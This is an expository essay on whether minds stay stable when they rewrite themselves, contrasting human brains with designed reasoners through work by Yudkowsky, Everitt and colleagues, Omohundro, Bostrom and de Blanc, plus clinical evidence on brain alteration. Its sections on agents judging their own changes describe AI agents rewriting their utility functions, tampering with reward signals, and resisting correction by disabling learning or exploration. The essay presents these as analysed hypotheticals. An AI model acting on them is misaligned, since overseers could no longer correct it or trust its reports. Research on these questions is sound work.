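# Stability under self-modification in human minds and in designed reasoners

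## The argument and the terms it uses

In writing about artificial intelligence, self-modification means a mind changing its own goals, its ways of reasoning, or the code or tissue it runs on. Learning a new fact does not count. AI alignment is the field concerned with getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Some writers in this field argue that a human mind able to rewrite itself would probably break or lose its values early on, whereas a reasoner designed for self-modification could change itself many times and keep its goals.

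Suppose a woman has a control panel for her own brain, with dials for memory, anxiety, attachment to other people and so on. She is tired of worrying, so she turns anxiety down. Much of her care for her children ran through the same circuits, but no label on the panel mentions this. Afterwards she feels better, but she can only judge the change with her altered brain. By contrast, a program that can edit its own source code might keep its goal in one file and its planning routine in another. It writes a faster planner, works out what that planner would do, and compares the result with the goal file before switching. Both the woman and the program have full access to themselves, but only the program can work out what a change will affect before making it.

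No such program exists at a general human level. Today's AI systems, such as large language models, come from training on data rather than from a design that somebody wrote and understood. The argument is about what people could build, and its steps are as follows.

1. To modify itself safely, a mind must predict what a change will do, judge the predicted result by the values it has now, and end up as a mind that keeps those values.
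2. Human-like minds do each of these things poorly.
3. People could design a reasoner that does them well.
4. So the first self-modification is riskier for a human-like mind than for a reasoner of that kind.

Premise 1 has some formal backing. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) modelled agents that choose actions by a utility function, a rule that assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent wants it. They concluded that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of its changes and scores the future with its current utility function. These conditions are the first two requirements of the premise.

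"Human-like mind" in premise 2 covers humans, enhanced humans, AIs built on the brain's principles, and brain emulations, or "uploads". An upload is a hypothetical computer simulation of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person does. It counts as human-like even though it runs on a computer and could in principle edit every simulated neuron, because the criterion is whether a mind's owner can follow the mind's structure.

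The conclusion is only comparative, so it could be true even if most people came through their first change unharmed, as long as the designed reasoner did better. It does not apply to an AI that lacks the design required by premise 3, however capable that AI may be.

### Where the argument came from

The argument developed at the end of the 1990s in mailing-list disputes among transhumanists, who hope to use technology to extend human abilities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, wanted to build an AI that would improve itself. Some of his opponents wanted to enhance humans first.

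In March 1999 a correspondent named Billy Brown asked why anyone worried about a human upload. He argued that if the brain is a huge mass of interconnected neural nets, a lone upload would make little progress in improving it before other uploads arrived. Yudkowsky (1999), in *>H: Upgrading*, thought the upload's position was even worse, and compared reading the brain's low-level algorithms to grasping the spirit of a painting pixel by pixel. He wrote that if he had to try, he would decode the interfaces between brain modules but leave their insides alone, add a new module for understanding neurons, keep backups, and operate on a duplicate of himself. Brown thought that an AI modelled closely on the brain would run into similar trouble, and Yudkowsky agreed. At this stage their complaint was only that brains are hard to improve, and neither man claimed that the upload would go mad or come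 to want different things.

Sanity and motivation entered the argument a year later, in an exchange with a correspondent who signed himself den Otter. Den Otter favoured gradual uploading because it would leave him in control. He also thought that an AI faced its greatest risk at the very beginning, when bad programming or bad hardware could wreck its mental structure. This worry about the first step was originally about machines, but Yudkowsky (2000), in *Re: Otter vs. Yudkowsky*, accepted it and applied it to humans. He argued that the same mishaps could ruin a person during the upload and the upgrades that followed. If the changes came slowly, the person would build new mental structure to replace the old. If several came at once, the person would be at serious risk of insanity. In either case, Yudkowsky could not tell what the person's motivations would be afterwards. When den Otter objected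 that an AI might make a very bad judgement call while upgrading itself, Yudkowsky replied that either of them might do the same, and that of the three he would trust the AI, because "The seed AI is designed to tolerate change. We are not."

He had little evidence for this beyond his own experience of introspection and case histories of brain damage, and nobody had an upload or a self-improving AI to examine. He put the odds at 10 to 70 per cent for the AI route and at most 0.1 per cent for an uploader. He based the second figure largely on the prospect of rival uploads fighting to the death, so it is not an estimate of how often upgraded people go mad.

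*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) defines a seed AI as an AI designed for self-understanding, self-modification and recursive self-improvement. Humans, by contrast, can think about their thoughts but not about individual neurons, and they cannot watch or deliberately adjust how attention shifts or memories form. The paper makes weaker claims about the early stages than the slogan of 2000 did. A young seed AI would understand only small parts of itself, would work on those parts using simple performance measures supplied by its programmers, and would for a long time contribute less than the programmers did. If that is right, its first self-modification would be minor and supervised, which is a good part of why it might be safe.

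Peter Suber, a philosopher at Earlham College, considered the same question at about the same time in *Saving Machines From Themselves* (2002) and was less impressed with machines. He granted that code gives a machine a perfectly precise tool for changing itself, but he expected precise tools to arrive long before precise knowledge of how to use them, for machines as for people. He thought a machine could probably find out how to enlarge its own memory, but would have to experiment to make its jokes funnier, and he considered trial and error on one's own code about as hazardous as trial and error in brain surgery. He saw no reason to think a machine mind would be simpler than a human one.

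This is a direct objection to premise 3. Suber thinks a mind of human ability will be about as hard to understand as a human mind, whatever it is made of, while Yudkowsky thinks its makers can choose an architecture that stays understandable as the mind grows. Nobody has built a general intelligence with such an architecture, so premise 3 remains a claim about what is possible in principle.

In late 2008, Hanson, Yudkowsky and colleagues debated in a series of posts how abruptly a self-improving machine might overtake the rest of the world. Several of the posts discussed brain emulations as another route to the same outcome. On 4 January 2009, Yudkowsky published "Growing Up is Hard", which sets out the full contrast between human minds and designed reasoners. He wrote that every part of the brain depends on the surrounding parts behaving as they always have, so a change that looks like an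 improvement may disrupt the rest. He compared this with a modular, cleanly designed AI that could make "a billion sequential upgrades" to itself with deterministic guarantees of correctness.

The billion is a figure of speech, but simple arithmetic shows why he needed the guarantees. Suppose each upgrade has an independent chance p of spoiling the goals, and that nothing ever repairs the damage. The chance that the goals survive n upgrades is then (1 − p)^n. If p is one in a million and n is a billion, that is roughly e^(−1000), which is effectively zero. For a 90 per cent chance of surviving a billion upgrades, p would have to be about one in ten billion. Ordinary testing does not deliver that level of reliability, which is why the argument relies on mathematical proof.

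Yudkowsky also conceded in the 2009 essay that building such an AI requires extremely precise knowledge from the start, while human enhancement has at least some chance of succeeding by trial and error. He was comparing two dangerous projects, and he presented his account of the dangers as his current understanding, not as something he had observed.

### Improvement, successors and approval

Recursive self-improvement is self-modification in which each improvement raises the ability to make the next one. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, gives the standard account in order to dispute it. On that account, an AI that can improve itself does so because greater capability helps with almost any goal, and the improved AI may be able to improve itself again, until nobody can control the result. Human history has a weaker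 version of this process, in which the improver itself does not improve. Yudkowsky pointed out in 2002 that culture has grown at an accelerating rate because knowledge helps people acquire more knowledge, but their brains have stayed much the same.

Much self-modification is neither recursive nor an improvement. The woman who turned down her anxiety, for example, did not become better at adjusting her brain. Suber distinguishes shallow changes from deep ones. Caffeine makes a shallow change because it leaves a person briefly more alert without altering the mind's structure. Gaining the power to believe anything one wishes, instantly, would take a deep change. The depth of a change does not depend on the tool's precision, since brain surgery is crude but can still make deep changes. The argument concerns deep changes, which recursion makes more dangerous because each round inherits the errors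 of earlier rounds.

A successor is whatever mind exists after a change, whether it is the old mind altered or a new one built to replace it. Shanahan (2011) uses the word in the same broad way. The term includes a person's future self, even though people do not usually think of tomorrow's self as somebody they are building. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of the problems that face an agent which is itself part of the world it acts on, explains that such an agent's future self has no special status and is just another part of its environment. The agent therefore has a problem of delegation. It decides exactly what the successor will be like, and then the successor, which may be far more intelligent, acts. The woman at her panel and an engineer building an AI are both in that position.

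Two terms describe how an agent chooses among possible successors. An agent is reflectively consistent in some respect if it approves of successors that are like it in that respect, though it may also approve of others that are not. Yudkowsky, in *Reflective stability*, calls an agent reflectively stable in some respect if it will build only successors that think similarly in that respect. His example of an agent that is reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable is a satisficer, which accepts any plan that is good enough.

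Suppose a satisficer that handles deliveries accepts any plan with an expected total of at least 100 parcels a day. It would approve building a copy of itself, because the copy would also choose a plan that meets this threshold. The satisficer is therefore reflectively consistent. But it would also approve building a maximiser, an agent that always picks the plan with the highest expected total. If the maximiser counts the same parcels and is equally competent, its plan will have an expected total at least as high as any plan the copy would choose. The satisficer is therefore not reflectively stable. Without making any error of calculation, it may hand over the deliveries to a successor that would take over every road in the country to deliver one more parcel.

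Some agents fail even the weaker condition. The usual example is an agent that follows causal decision theory, a rule for weighing each act by the effects it causes. If such an agent can rewrite its decision rule, it will approve only rules that differ from its current one. By contrast, an agent that wants only paperclips will build only successors that want paperclips, because any other kind would make fewer paperclips.

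Stability in these definitions is stability "in some respect", so an agent can be stable in one respect and not in others. The paperclip agent is stable in its goal but might still replace its whole method of planning tomorrow. The argument requires only that a designed reasoner's values survive, even if everything else about it changes.

"Stable" also doesn't mean "good". The paperclip agent is as stable as anything could be. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes an equally stable AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 metres tall. However much it reflects, it keeps this wish, because acting on it produces cheesecakes.

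### Three ways for a change to go wrong

Madness, lost values and bad judgement are different dangers, and evidence for one may not be evidence for the others. People who state the argument often move from one to the next within a few sentences, as though they were the same.

Functional breakdown is a loss of sanity or competence. Suber imagines a machine that deletes a parenthesis from its own code and ends up paralysed, or too ignorant to see what has happened and reverse it. Its values may be unchanged, but it can no longer act on them.

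Value drift changes what a mind ultimately cares about, in a way its earlier self would not have endorsed, but leaves its competence intact. One of Suber's machines sets out to make itself less narcissistic and ends up wanting to advance its own ends at other people's expense. In a longer example, a machine revises its code to pursue one desire and acquires a second as a side effect, then revises its code to pursue the second and acquires a third. Suber sees no reason why the series should stop, or why it should never produce a desire that is abhorrent by earlier standards. A mind that has drifted may be able to undo the change but see no reason to, whereas a mind that has broken down may be unable to undo it.

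Suber is unsure that drift is always a loss, because many sane adults have become people their younger selves would have deplored, and are glad of it. This is a fair point about whose judgement should count, but it does not help the earlier self, who must decide whether to make the change.

The remaining danger is that a sane mind with intact values approves a bad change because it misjudges the change. This mistaken decision can cause a breakdown or drift. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (2020) analyses such agents mathematically and finds that the kind of limitation matters a good deal. If an agent optimises imperfectly, and so sometimes picks a worse option than it could have, its alignment with its original goals can deteriorate exponentially through self-modification. An agent whose only fault is inaccurate knowledge does not become misaligned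 in this way. The result comes from a simple theoretical model, but it is in some tension with premise 1, which puts predicting the change first among the requirements.

There is also reason to doubt that such mistakes must be common. *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem* argues that an AI with the right values and well-calibrated beliefs, meaning that it is as confident as its record warrants, would properly balance reliability and efficiency when designing a successor, without being taught caution separately. Likewise, a woman who knew how little she understood of her own brain would choose not to change it. Ignorance alone would therefore not make her first change dangerous, because she would also have to be overconfident or under pressure to go ahead. The paper takes that pressure seriously, since a careful agent may rightly refuse every risky change and then fall behind competitors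 who let the values of their systems shift.

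## How an agent judges a change to its own goals

An agent that pursues a goal usually has a reason to keep that goal, even if it has no special attachment to it. If its goal changes, its successor will work for the new goal and neglect the old one. The agent judges the change while it still has the old goal, so it counts that neglect as a loss.

Suppose an agent runs a factory and cares only about how many paperclips it makes. If it keeps this goal, the factory will make 1,000 paperclips. The agent could instead rewrite itself to care only about staples. Staples are easier to make, so the rewritten agent would produce 5,000 of them, plus the 10 paperclips already on the line. Or the agent could rewrite itself to give every outcome a score of one million, and then it would have no reason to make anything.

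| Choice | What the factory makes | Score by the present goal | Score by the goal it would have afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the paperclip goal | 1,000 paperclips | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Switch to staples | 10 paperclips, 5,000 staples | 10 | 5,000 |
| Count every outcome as a million | nothing | 0 | 1,000,000 |

The agent should stay as it is if it judges the change by its present goal. If it judges by the goal it would have afterwards, it should shut the factory and consider the result a great success. The numbers in the last column have no common unit, since nothing makes one staple worth one paperclip. An agent that maximises that column will drift towards whichever goal is easiest to satisfy.

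An agent that scores changes by its present goal will still accept some changes to that goal. If a staple company offered it 2,000 paperclips for switching goals, the agent would accept, because 2,010 paperclips are better than 1,000. It would also accept some risk of a goal change. Suppose a new planning routine would raise output to 1,300 paperclips but has a probability p of turning the successor into the staple-maker. The agent should install the routine if 1,300(1 − p) + 10p is more than 1,000, which is true for any p below about 23 per cent.

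An agent can judge every change correctly by its present goal and still probably lose that goal after enough gambles of this kind. Suppose each upgrade multiplies paperclip output by 1.3 but has a 20 per cent chance of permanently removing the goal. Each upgrade is worth taking, because it multiplies expected output by 0.8 × 1.3, or 1.04. After ten upgrades, the expected number of paperclips has risen by nearly half, but the chance that the agent still wants paperclips is only about 11 per cent.

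### Goal preservation and its exceptions

In an influential early paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2008) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless something explicitly counteracts them, and that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions. In a talk the same year, published in transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he said that self-modification calls for particular care because its effects last. A more efficient algorithm benefits the system for the rest of its existence, but a change that subtly alters its goals does damage for just as long. He therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely and write down their goals explicitly before changing anything.

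Omohundro's standard example is a chess robot. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he argues that the robot would resist anyone who tried to make it value checkers too, because it would then play less chess.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the same tendency goal-content integrity and lists it among the aims that would help an agent achieve almost any final goal. It applies only to final goals, since a sensible agent changes its subgoals whenever it learns something relevant. Bostrom thinks that for software it is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because a program that can copy itself need not preserve any particular copy as long as something continues to pursue the goal.

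Both men allow exceptions. An agent may have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. It may also delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and will probably never matter.

The remaining exceptions involve other agents. Suppose a rival threatens to burn down the paperclip factory unless it receives 400 of the 1,000 paperclips. If the agent visibly rewrites itself to value revenge no matter what it loses, the rival may give up, and the agent keeps all 1,000. Omohundro credits this idea to Carl Shulman. Bostrom adds that an agent might make keeping promises a final goal, and let others verify this, because nobody would otherwise trade with it. Desperate agents may also accept a change to their goals. In Omohundro's examples, a very poor system takes payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system prefers altered goals to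 destruction.

Omohundro regards these cases as rare. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) gives more weight to the strategic ones. It argues that the changes an artificial general intelligence makes for strategic reasons would probably depend on its intelligence, and that systems with quite different goals might converge on similar additions. This seems plausible where many agents can inspect one another's code, but much less so for an agent with no rivals.

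In all of these exceptions the agent's present goals approve the change, so it is not value drift. But the change may still be permanent. The paperclip agent now cares about revenge as well as paperclips, so it would not want to lose its taste for revenge even after the threat has passed.

### Three ways of valuing the future

Everitt and colleagues turned this informal argument into theorems. In their model, an agent takes an action at each time step and receives a percept, which is whatever its sensors report. The sequence of actions and percepts so far is called the history. The agent has a belief, which gives the probability of each possible next percept, and a utility function, which scores each step between 0 and 1. The agent adds up these scores after multiplying each later score by a further discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1. The total can therefore never exceed 1/(1 − γ),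 which is 100 if γ is 0.99.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. One policy can produce different behaviour after different experiences, so an ordinary learning program does not count as self-modifying in this model. To modify itself, the agent has to replace its policy or the utility function from which the policy follows. Each action therefore combines a move in the world with a choice of the policy or utility function for the next step.

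The agent can make almost any such replacement at any moment. Everitt and colleagues exaggerated this power on purpose, reasoning that if an agent with nearly unlimited access to itself does no harm, an agent with less access won't either.

They then compared three agents that value the future differently. The table below applies their definitions to the factory, ignoring discounting and leaving the scores as plain counts.

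| Agent | Which utility function scores later steps? | Which policy does it expect to act later? | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching to staples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the one in force at the time | either (the result is the same) | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Ignorant | the present one | the present one | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Realistic | the present one | the one in force at the time | 1,000 | 10 |

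A hedonistic agent has an incentive to change its goals. If it installs a utility function that always returns 1, every later step scores 1 and the total is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible. In the paper's example, an agent learning to play chess through a text interface discovers a bug that lets it send a command to replace its utility function. Once it has done so, it has no further use for chess and needs only to make sure that nobody changes the function back. In the worst case it cares only about its own survival, though it might equally become indifferent to being switched off. The paper leaves open which would happen.

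Today's self-improving systems can run into a related problem when they also revise the criteria they use to evaluate their own updates. A higher score may then reflect the new criteria rather than better performance, as Pu, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models*.

The ignorant agent predicts the future as though it will always follow its present policy. It expects to go on making paperclips even after it has switched to staples, so switching and not switching look equally good. Everitt and colleagues proved that any two plans that differ only in a self-modification have the same value for such an agent. It therefore has no incentive to change itself or to avoid doing so by accident. Designers can easily build an agent like this if they assume that its actions affect only the outside world. A Mars rover that drives into a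 rock and damages its own computer has modified itself in this sense.

For the realistic agent, Everitt and colleagues proved that self-modification is safe. Let π₁ be the agent's first policy, πₜ the policy in force at step t, h the history up to that point, and Q₁ the expected future total as scored by the original utility function. If π₁ is optimal, then

Q₁(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁(h, π₁(h))

at every later step. However often the agent has rewritten itself, it acts as well by its original goal as it would have done without any rewriting.

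The proof goes one step at a time. Under the agent's belief, every percept has a probability above zero, so installing a successor that would act worse than π₁ after some percept has a lower expected value than keeping π₁. An optimal agent would therefore not install it. The same reasoning applies to each later step.

Everitt and colleagues concede that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because these agents by definition maximise their original utility while taking their changes into account. Their theorem still improves on an earlier result by Bill Hibbard, who had shown that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself. They showed that every optimal policy is harmless, even if the agent breaks ties at random.

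Harmless changes may still be useful. For example, a realistic agent can replace its code with a faster version that behaves in essentially the same way. Its designers do not have to write a penalty for self-modification into its goals, and such a penalty might not work anyway. Omohundro considered giving a system a kind of revulsion against changing its own code, and predicted that the system would build other machines to do the modified computations.

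### What the theorem assumes

The result assumes an idealised agent that knows exactly which policy each of its actions will install and chooses perfectly. It also assumes that the agent's utility function neither rewards nor punishes self-modification itself, and that its percepts do not depend on which modifications it has made. The guarantee covers only situations that the agent actually reaches, so a successor might behave badly in situations that its own choices prevent.

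These assumptions exclude all the exceptions that Omohundro and Bostrom describe. If percepts do not depend on modifications, no rival can back down because it sees that the agent now values revenge. A utility function that ignores modifications cannot include a wish to become compassionate. Storing goals uses no resources in the model, so the agent has no reason to trim them. The theorem and the exceptions are therefore consistent, but an agent that lives among other agents may not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

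Realistic agents will also resist correction if their designers gave them the wrong utility function. If the designers intend the function to change as the agent learns more about what people want, the agent will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning, because it scores the future by its current function. Designers also often add routines that make an agent try unfamiliar actions from time to time, so that it doesn't settle on a false picture of the world. A realistic agent may remove these routines, since such experiments usually lower its expected score.

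### Goals tied to a signal

Many AI systems learn from a reward signal, and the simplest way to describe their goal is "receive as much reward as possible". A realistic agent with this goal will not change it. But Everitt and colleagues note that their theorem does not rule out tampering with the source of the signal. The chess agent might keep its utility function unchanged but, instead of playing chess as its designers intended, reprogram the chessboard to report wins that never took place.

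Omohundro describes a robot that keeps its number of wins in an internal register. If its goal is to make that number as large as possible, it can add to the register directly. He compares this to experiments in which rats with wires in their brains' pleasure centres pressed a button for stimulation and refused food.

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) studies this problem formally by giving agents a "delusion box", a device that lets them control their own inputs. With the box, agents that seek reward, try to reach a goal or try to predict their inputs correctly no longer behave as intended. Only the fourth kind, which seeks knowledge, still does, presumably because it learns nothing from inputs it has chosen.

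Omohundro's remedy is to state the goal in terms of the world, so that the robot aims to win actual games and doesn't value the register for its own sake. This removes the motive for tampering, but the goal then depends on how the agent describes the world, and that description may change.

### Goals that a new world-model leaves undefined

An agent's ontology is the set of things and states that its model of the world contains. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent that learned classical physics and aims to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are not fundamental, so its new model may not mention them. The goal is unchanged, but the agent can no longer tell which states of the world satisfy it.

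De Blanc tested a possible solution on a small problem. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, but it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between them. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations, so its utility function, which assigns values to four states, now needs values for five.

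De Blanc's method uses a pair of maps to translate between the two models. One map turns each state of the new model into a set of probabilities over states of the old one, and the other does the reverse. With a good pair of maps, the agent should be able to translate a new state into the old model, predict there what a move will do, translate the result back, and get nearly the same answer as the new model gives directly. The same should hold when starting from the old model. De Blanc measured the mismatch with Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and had a program search for the maps that made it smallest.

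The best result from ten runs matched the two ends of the new corridor with the two ends of the old one. It split the middle location almost evenly between the two old middle locations. The translated goal gave a value of 1 to the right-hand end and 0 to the other locations, as most people would expect.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc. It applies only to models with a finite number of states and becomes impractical to compute for large ones. It also relies on a rule that the original goal did not contain. De Blanc tentatively allows that the agent might reasonably stand one step short of the right-hand end, since the corridor is longer than it thought. The old utility function can't determine whether it should, because it has no values for a five-location corridor. An agent in this position therefore can't choose a successor by its present goal alone.

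The theorem of Everitt and colleagues avoids this problem because its utility functions are defined over actions and percepts. The agent's sensors stay the same when its theories change, so the goal always has a definite value. De Blanc recognises this solution but finds it unsatisfactory, because designers care about changes in the world and any signal is only a proxy for them. A goal defined over percepts survives a change of theory, but it gives the agent an incentive to tamper with those percepts. Defining the goal in terms of the world removes that incentive, but the goal may lose its meaning as the agent learns. None of these papers offers a general way to avoid both problems, although a system that keeps improving its understanding is likely to meet them.

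### Reasoners that are only nearly perfect

Real agents don't choose perfectly. Jakub Tětek, Marek Sklenka and Tomáš Gavenčiak kept the model of Everitt and colleagues but gave the agent small flaws. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, they calculated the most value each flaw could make the agent lose. They measured this loss as valued at step t, counting only the value still attainable from then on.

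The table gives their bounds, with a worked example in which γ is 0.99 and the most an agent can achieve is therefore 100.

| Flaw | Bound on the loss at step t | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Choices fall short of the best by up to ε in total expected value | the smaller of ε/γ^(t−1) and 1/(1 − γ) | with ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.1 at first and 100 after about 690 steps |
| The utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | with ε = 0.001, it is always 0.2 |
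| Probabilities for the next percept are wrong by up to ε | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | with ε = 0.001, it is always about 18 |
| The agent discounts the future too steeply | depends on the true and mistaken discount factors | constant |

The loss from imperfect choice can grow over time because the agent discounts the future. At the first step, a loss of δ at step t counts as only γ^(t−1)δ. The first agent tolerates a discounted loss of up to ε, so it may approve a chain of successors in which δ is as large as ε/γ^(t−1). In the example, this limit grows tenfold about every 229 steps until it reaches the largest possible loss. Steeper discounting makes it grow faster.

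The other three agents choose perfectly by slightly mistaken standards. They never adopt a successor that looks worse to them, so being able to self-modify doesn't add to the losses they would have suffered anyway. The loss stays constant, but it may still be large. In the example, an agent whose beliefs are off by a tenth of a percentage point could lose 18 per cent of everything attainable.

To show that the growing loss can occur, Tětek and colleagues constructed a chain of policies, each of which installs the next. The early policies act perfectly, but after a certain late step all of them act as badly as possible. The first agent accepts the whole chain because the bad actions are so far in the future that they barely affect its evaluation. A flawed agent might also accept a successor that fails completely in some rare circumstance, since the rarity keeps the expected loss small.

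The first agent never loses more than ε by its own discounted standard. The deterioration matters only to someone who discounts the distant future less than the agent does. Tětek and colleagues think this mismatch will be common, because designers may add discounting simply to make the computation manageable. They also stress that their result is a worst case and that many flawed agents would do much better. The model leaves out human operators who could correct the agent, and it caps every error at a fixed size, whereas a real agent might make mostly tiny errors and an occasional large one.

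An agent that knew about its own flaw might be more cautious. Tětek and colleagues left this question open but noted that, in their model, the flaw would also affect the agent's reasoning about the flaw.

The ignorant agents in this model are mistaken only about the outside world. They still know exactly which policy they are installing, so the result does not show that ignorance is relatively harmless in general or that an agent need not predict its changes very well. An agent that misunderstands its own workings, like the brain owner who turns the wrong dial or the program that misreads its own code, may choose a worse successor than it intended. This looks much more like imperfect choice, the flaw that can grow.

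### The conditions a mind would have to meet

These results make premise 1 of the argument more exact, and suggest four conditions for comparing human-like minds with machines.

1. The mind has a definite utility function, which still assigns values when its understanding of the world changes.
2. It can correctly forecast how its successor will behave.
3. It scores this forecast by its present goals.
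4. It chooses very nearly the best option, and gives the distant future its proper weight.

Omohundro thinks a self-improving system without a definite utility function would acquire one, though this is not obvious. An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, wasting resources without becoming better off. Other agents could also exploit its inconsistency for profit. A self-improving system would therefore have a reason to find and remove such inconsistencies, until it behaved as though it were maximising a single utility function.

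Bostrom is more doubtful. An agent that doesn't expect to meet anybody clever enough to exploit it may lose little by remaining inconsistent, and it avoids the effort of reform. Even if Omohundro is right about the pressure to be consistent, the three cities can be put in order in several ways, and that pressure does not favour any particular one. An agent that begins with conflicting wishes, as humans do, has no settled utility function to help it decide which of them to give up.

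Bostrom's example of a prospective parent shows how condition 3 applies to people. Someone may decide to have a child, expecting to love it in a way they don't yet. They are judging by their present goals if they choose this because they already want to become a loving parent, but they are reasoning like the hedonistic agent if they choose it only because their future self will be satisfied. The woman who turned down her anxiety makes the same mistake if she judges the change by how she feels afterwards.

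Designers could build a reasoner that meets conditions 1 and 3, at least while its model of the world stays fixed, by writing down its utility function and requiring it to judge every proposed change by that function. Condition 2 is harder to build in. A reasoner that designs a more capable successor cannot work out everything the successor will do, so it needs some other reason to trust it.

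## Why brains tolerate alteration badly

A person who alters her own brain also has to forecast how her altered self will behave, but without design documents. In "Growing Up is Hard", Yudkowsky argues from how brains evolved that each part depends on the others staying as they are. Natural selection tested the frontal lobe, like every other part, only in brains where the rest worked in the usual way.

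If somebody improves one part of a brain, the parts connected to it will receive signals outside the range they evolved to handle. Some will still work, because a simple solution to one problem occasionally solves others too. But none of our ancestors had their brains upgraded, so selection can't have favoured brains that tolerate upgrades well.

Each change to a brain leaves less tolerance for the next. Suppose that a brain can absorb 10 units of disturbance and that each upgrade adds 3. The first three upgrades go well, but the fourth causes a breakdown, although it is no more drastic than the others. By then the owner may have concluded from her three successes that she is good at upgrading her brain. Real disturbances might sometimes cancel out. If they add up, though, each change is more dangerous than the last. If the risks were independent, the overall chance of a breakdown would still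 rise with the number of changes, but the risk from each change would stay the same.

Somebody with enough knowledge could alter a brain and keep it in balance. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that changes one thing in a human brain while adjusting the five things that depend on it and the twenty that depend on those. Without that knowledge, he thinks, human enhancement would be "a desperate race against madness".

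### Williams syndrome and psychosis

Yudkowsky's main example is Williams syndrome, which he takes from *The Symbolic Species*, a book about the evolution of language by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. People with the syndrome are missing a stretch of chromosome 7. They are strikingly sociable, and as children they show little fear of strangers. They are much better at talking than at handling shapes or arithmetic. Deacon noted that the rear part of their cortex is small, while their frontal lobes are close to normal size. He proposed that frontal signals therefore override other signals more often than they should, including the frontal signals that direct attention to speech and to other people.

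Suppose the frontal lobes normally supply 30 of every 100 units of signal. If the rest of the brain shrinks and supplies 40 units instead of 70, the frontal share rises from 30 to 43 per cent, even though the frontal lobes haven't changed. Someone who enlarged her frontal lobes, reasoning that this is how apes became human, would also raise the frontal share.

Later research supports only part of Deacon's account. Yudkowsky wrote that people with the syndrome often speak early, but most of them start late. Jon Brock's review, *Language Abilities in Williams Syndrome* (2007), found that they understand more words than their other abilities would predict, but that their grammar is no better than expected. For *Neural Correlates of Genetically Abnormal Social Cognition in Williams Syndrome* (2005), Andreas Meyer-Lindenberg and colleagues scanned people with the syndrome and found that the amygdala,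 a structure involved in fear, reacted less than usual to threatening faces and more than usual to threatening scenes. Its interaction with the frontal regions that regulate it was also abnormal. This looks more like faulty regulation than frontal lobes overpowering everything else.

The genes are also missing from conception, so the whole brain develops differently. The syndrome is good evidence that a single biological cause can affect sociability, fear and spatial skill together. It is much weaker evidence about what would happen if an adult enlarged one region of a developed brain.

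Yudkowsky's other example is psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that may involve delusions or hallucinations. He compared it to a fever because it has many possible causes, including drugs, brain tumours and lack of sleep. The leading explanations in 2009 were too much dopamine in one part of the brain or too little glutamate in another. Both chemicals carry signals between neurons. He concluded that an imbalance so slight that years of brain scanning had failed to pin it down was enough to cause psychosis.

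Researchers still take both glutamate and dopamine seriously as possible factors in psychosis. Ketamine, which blocks one type of glutamate receptor, can produce psychotic symptoms for an hour or two in healthy volunteers, and heavy use of amphetamine, which releases dopamine, can produce them for longer. So a chemical disturbance can be enough to cause symptoms even in a normal brain, but that disturbance isn't necessarily slight. Scanners measure brain chemistry crudely and may miss a large change in a small circuit. Schizophrenia, the best-known psychotic illness, also involves many genes and begins to develop long before the first symptoms, so it is a poor model of a single small change to a healthy brain. Surveys suggest that about three people in a hundred have a psychotic disorder at some point in their lives. The rest go through fevers, bad diets and sleepless nights without developing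 one, which suggests that brains tolerate more alteration than Yudkowsky's account allows.

### Drugs and electrodes that alter motives

More direct evidence comes from patients whose brains doctors have altered on purpose. Parkinson's disease kills cells that produce dopamine, which the brain needs to control movement. To help them move, many patients take dopamine agonists, drugs that activate dopamine receptors. These drugs also act on the brain's reward pathways (Martins, Faria and colleagues, 2021, *Impulse control disorders and dopamine agonists*), and some patients begin to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively.

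Daniel Weintraub and colleagues interviewed 3,090 patients in the United States and Canada about these impulse-control disorders. They picked patients at random during scheduled clinic visits, and a manufacturer supported the study, according to NEJM Clinician's *More data on dopamine agonist–associated impulse control disorders*. Binck, Pauly and colleagues (2020) made a similar comparison among 470 patients in Luxembourg in *Contributing Factors and Evolution of Impulse Control Disorder*. Jean-Christophe Corvol and colleagues instead followed 411 recently diagnosed patients for an average of about three years and looked for new cases among the 306 who had no such disorder at the start.

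| Study | What it measured | With an agonist | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weintraub and colleagues | patients with a disorder when interviewed | 17.1% | 6.9% |
| Binck and colleagues | patients with a disorder when examined | 15.4% | 6.9% |
| Corvol and colleagues | patients who would develop one within five years | 52% | 12% |

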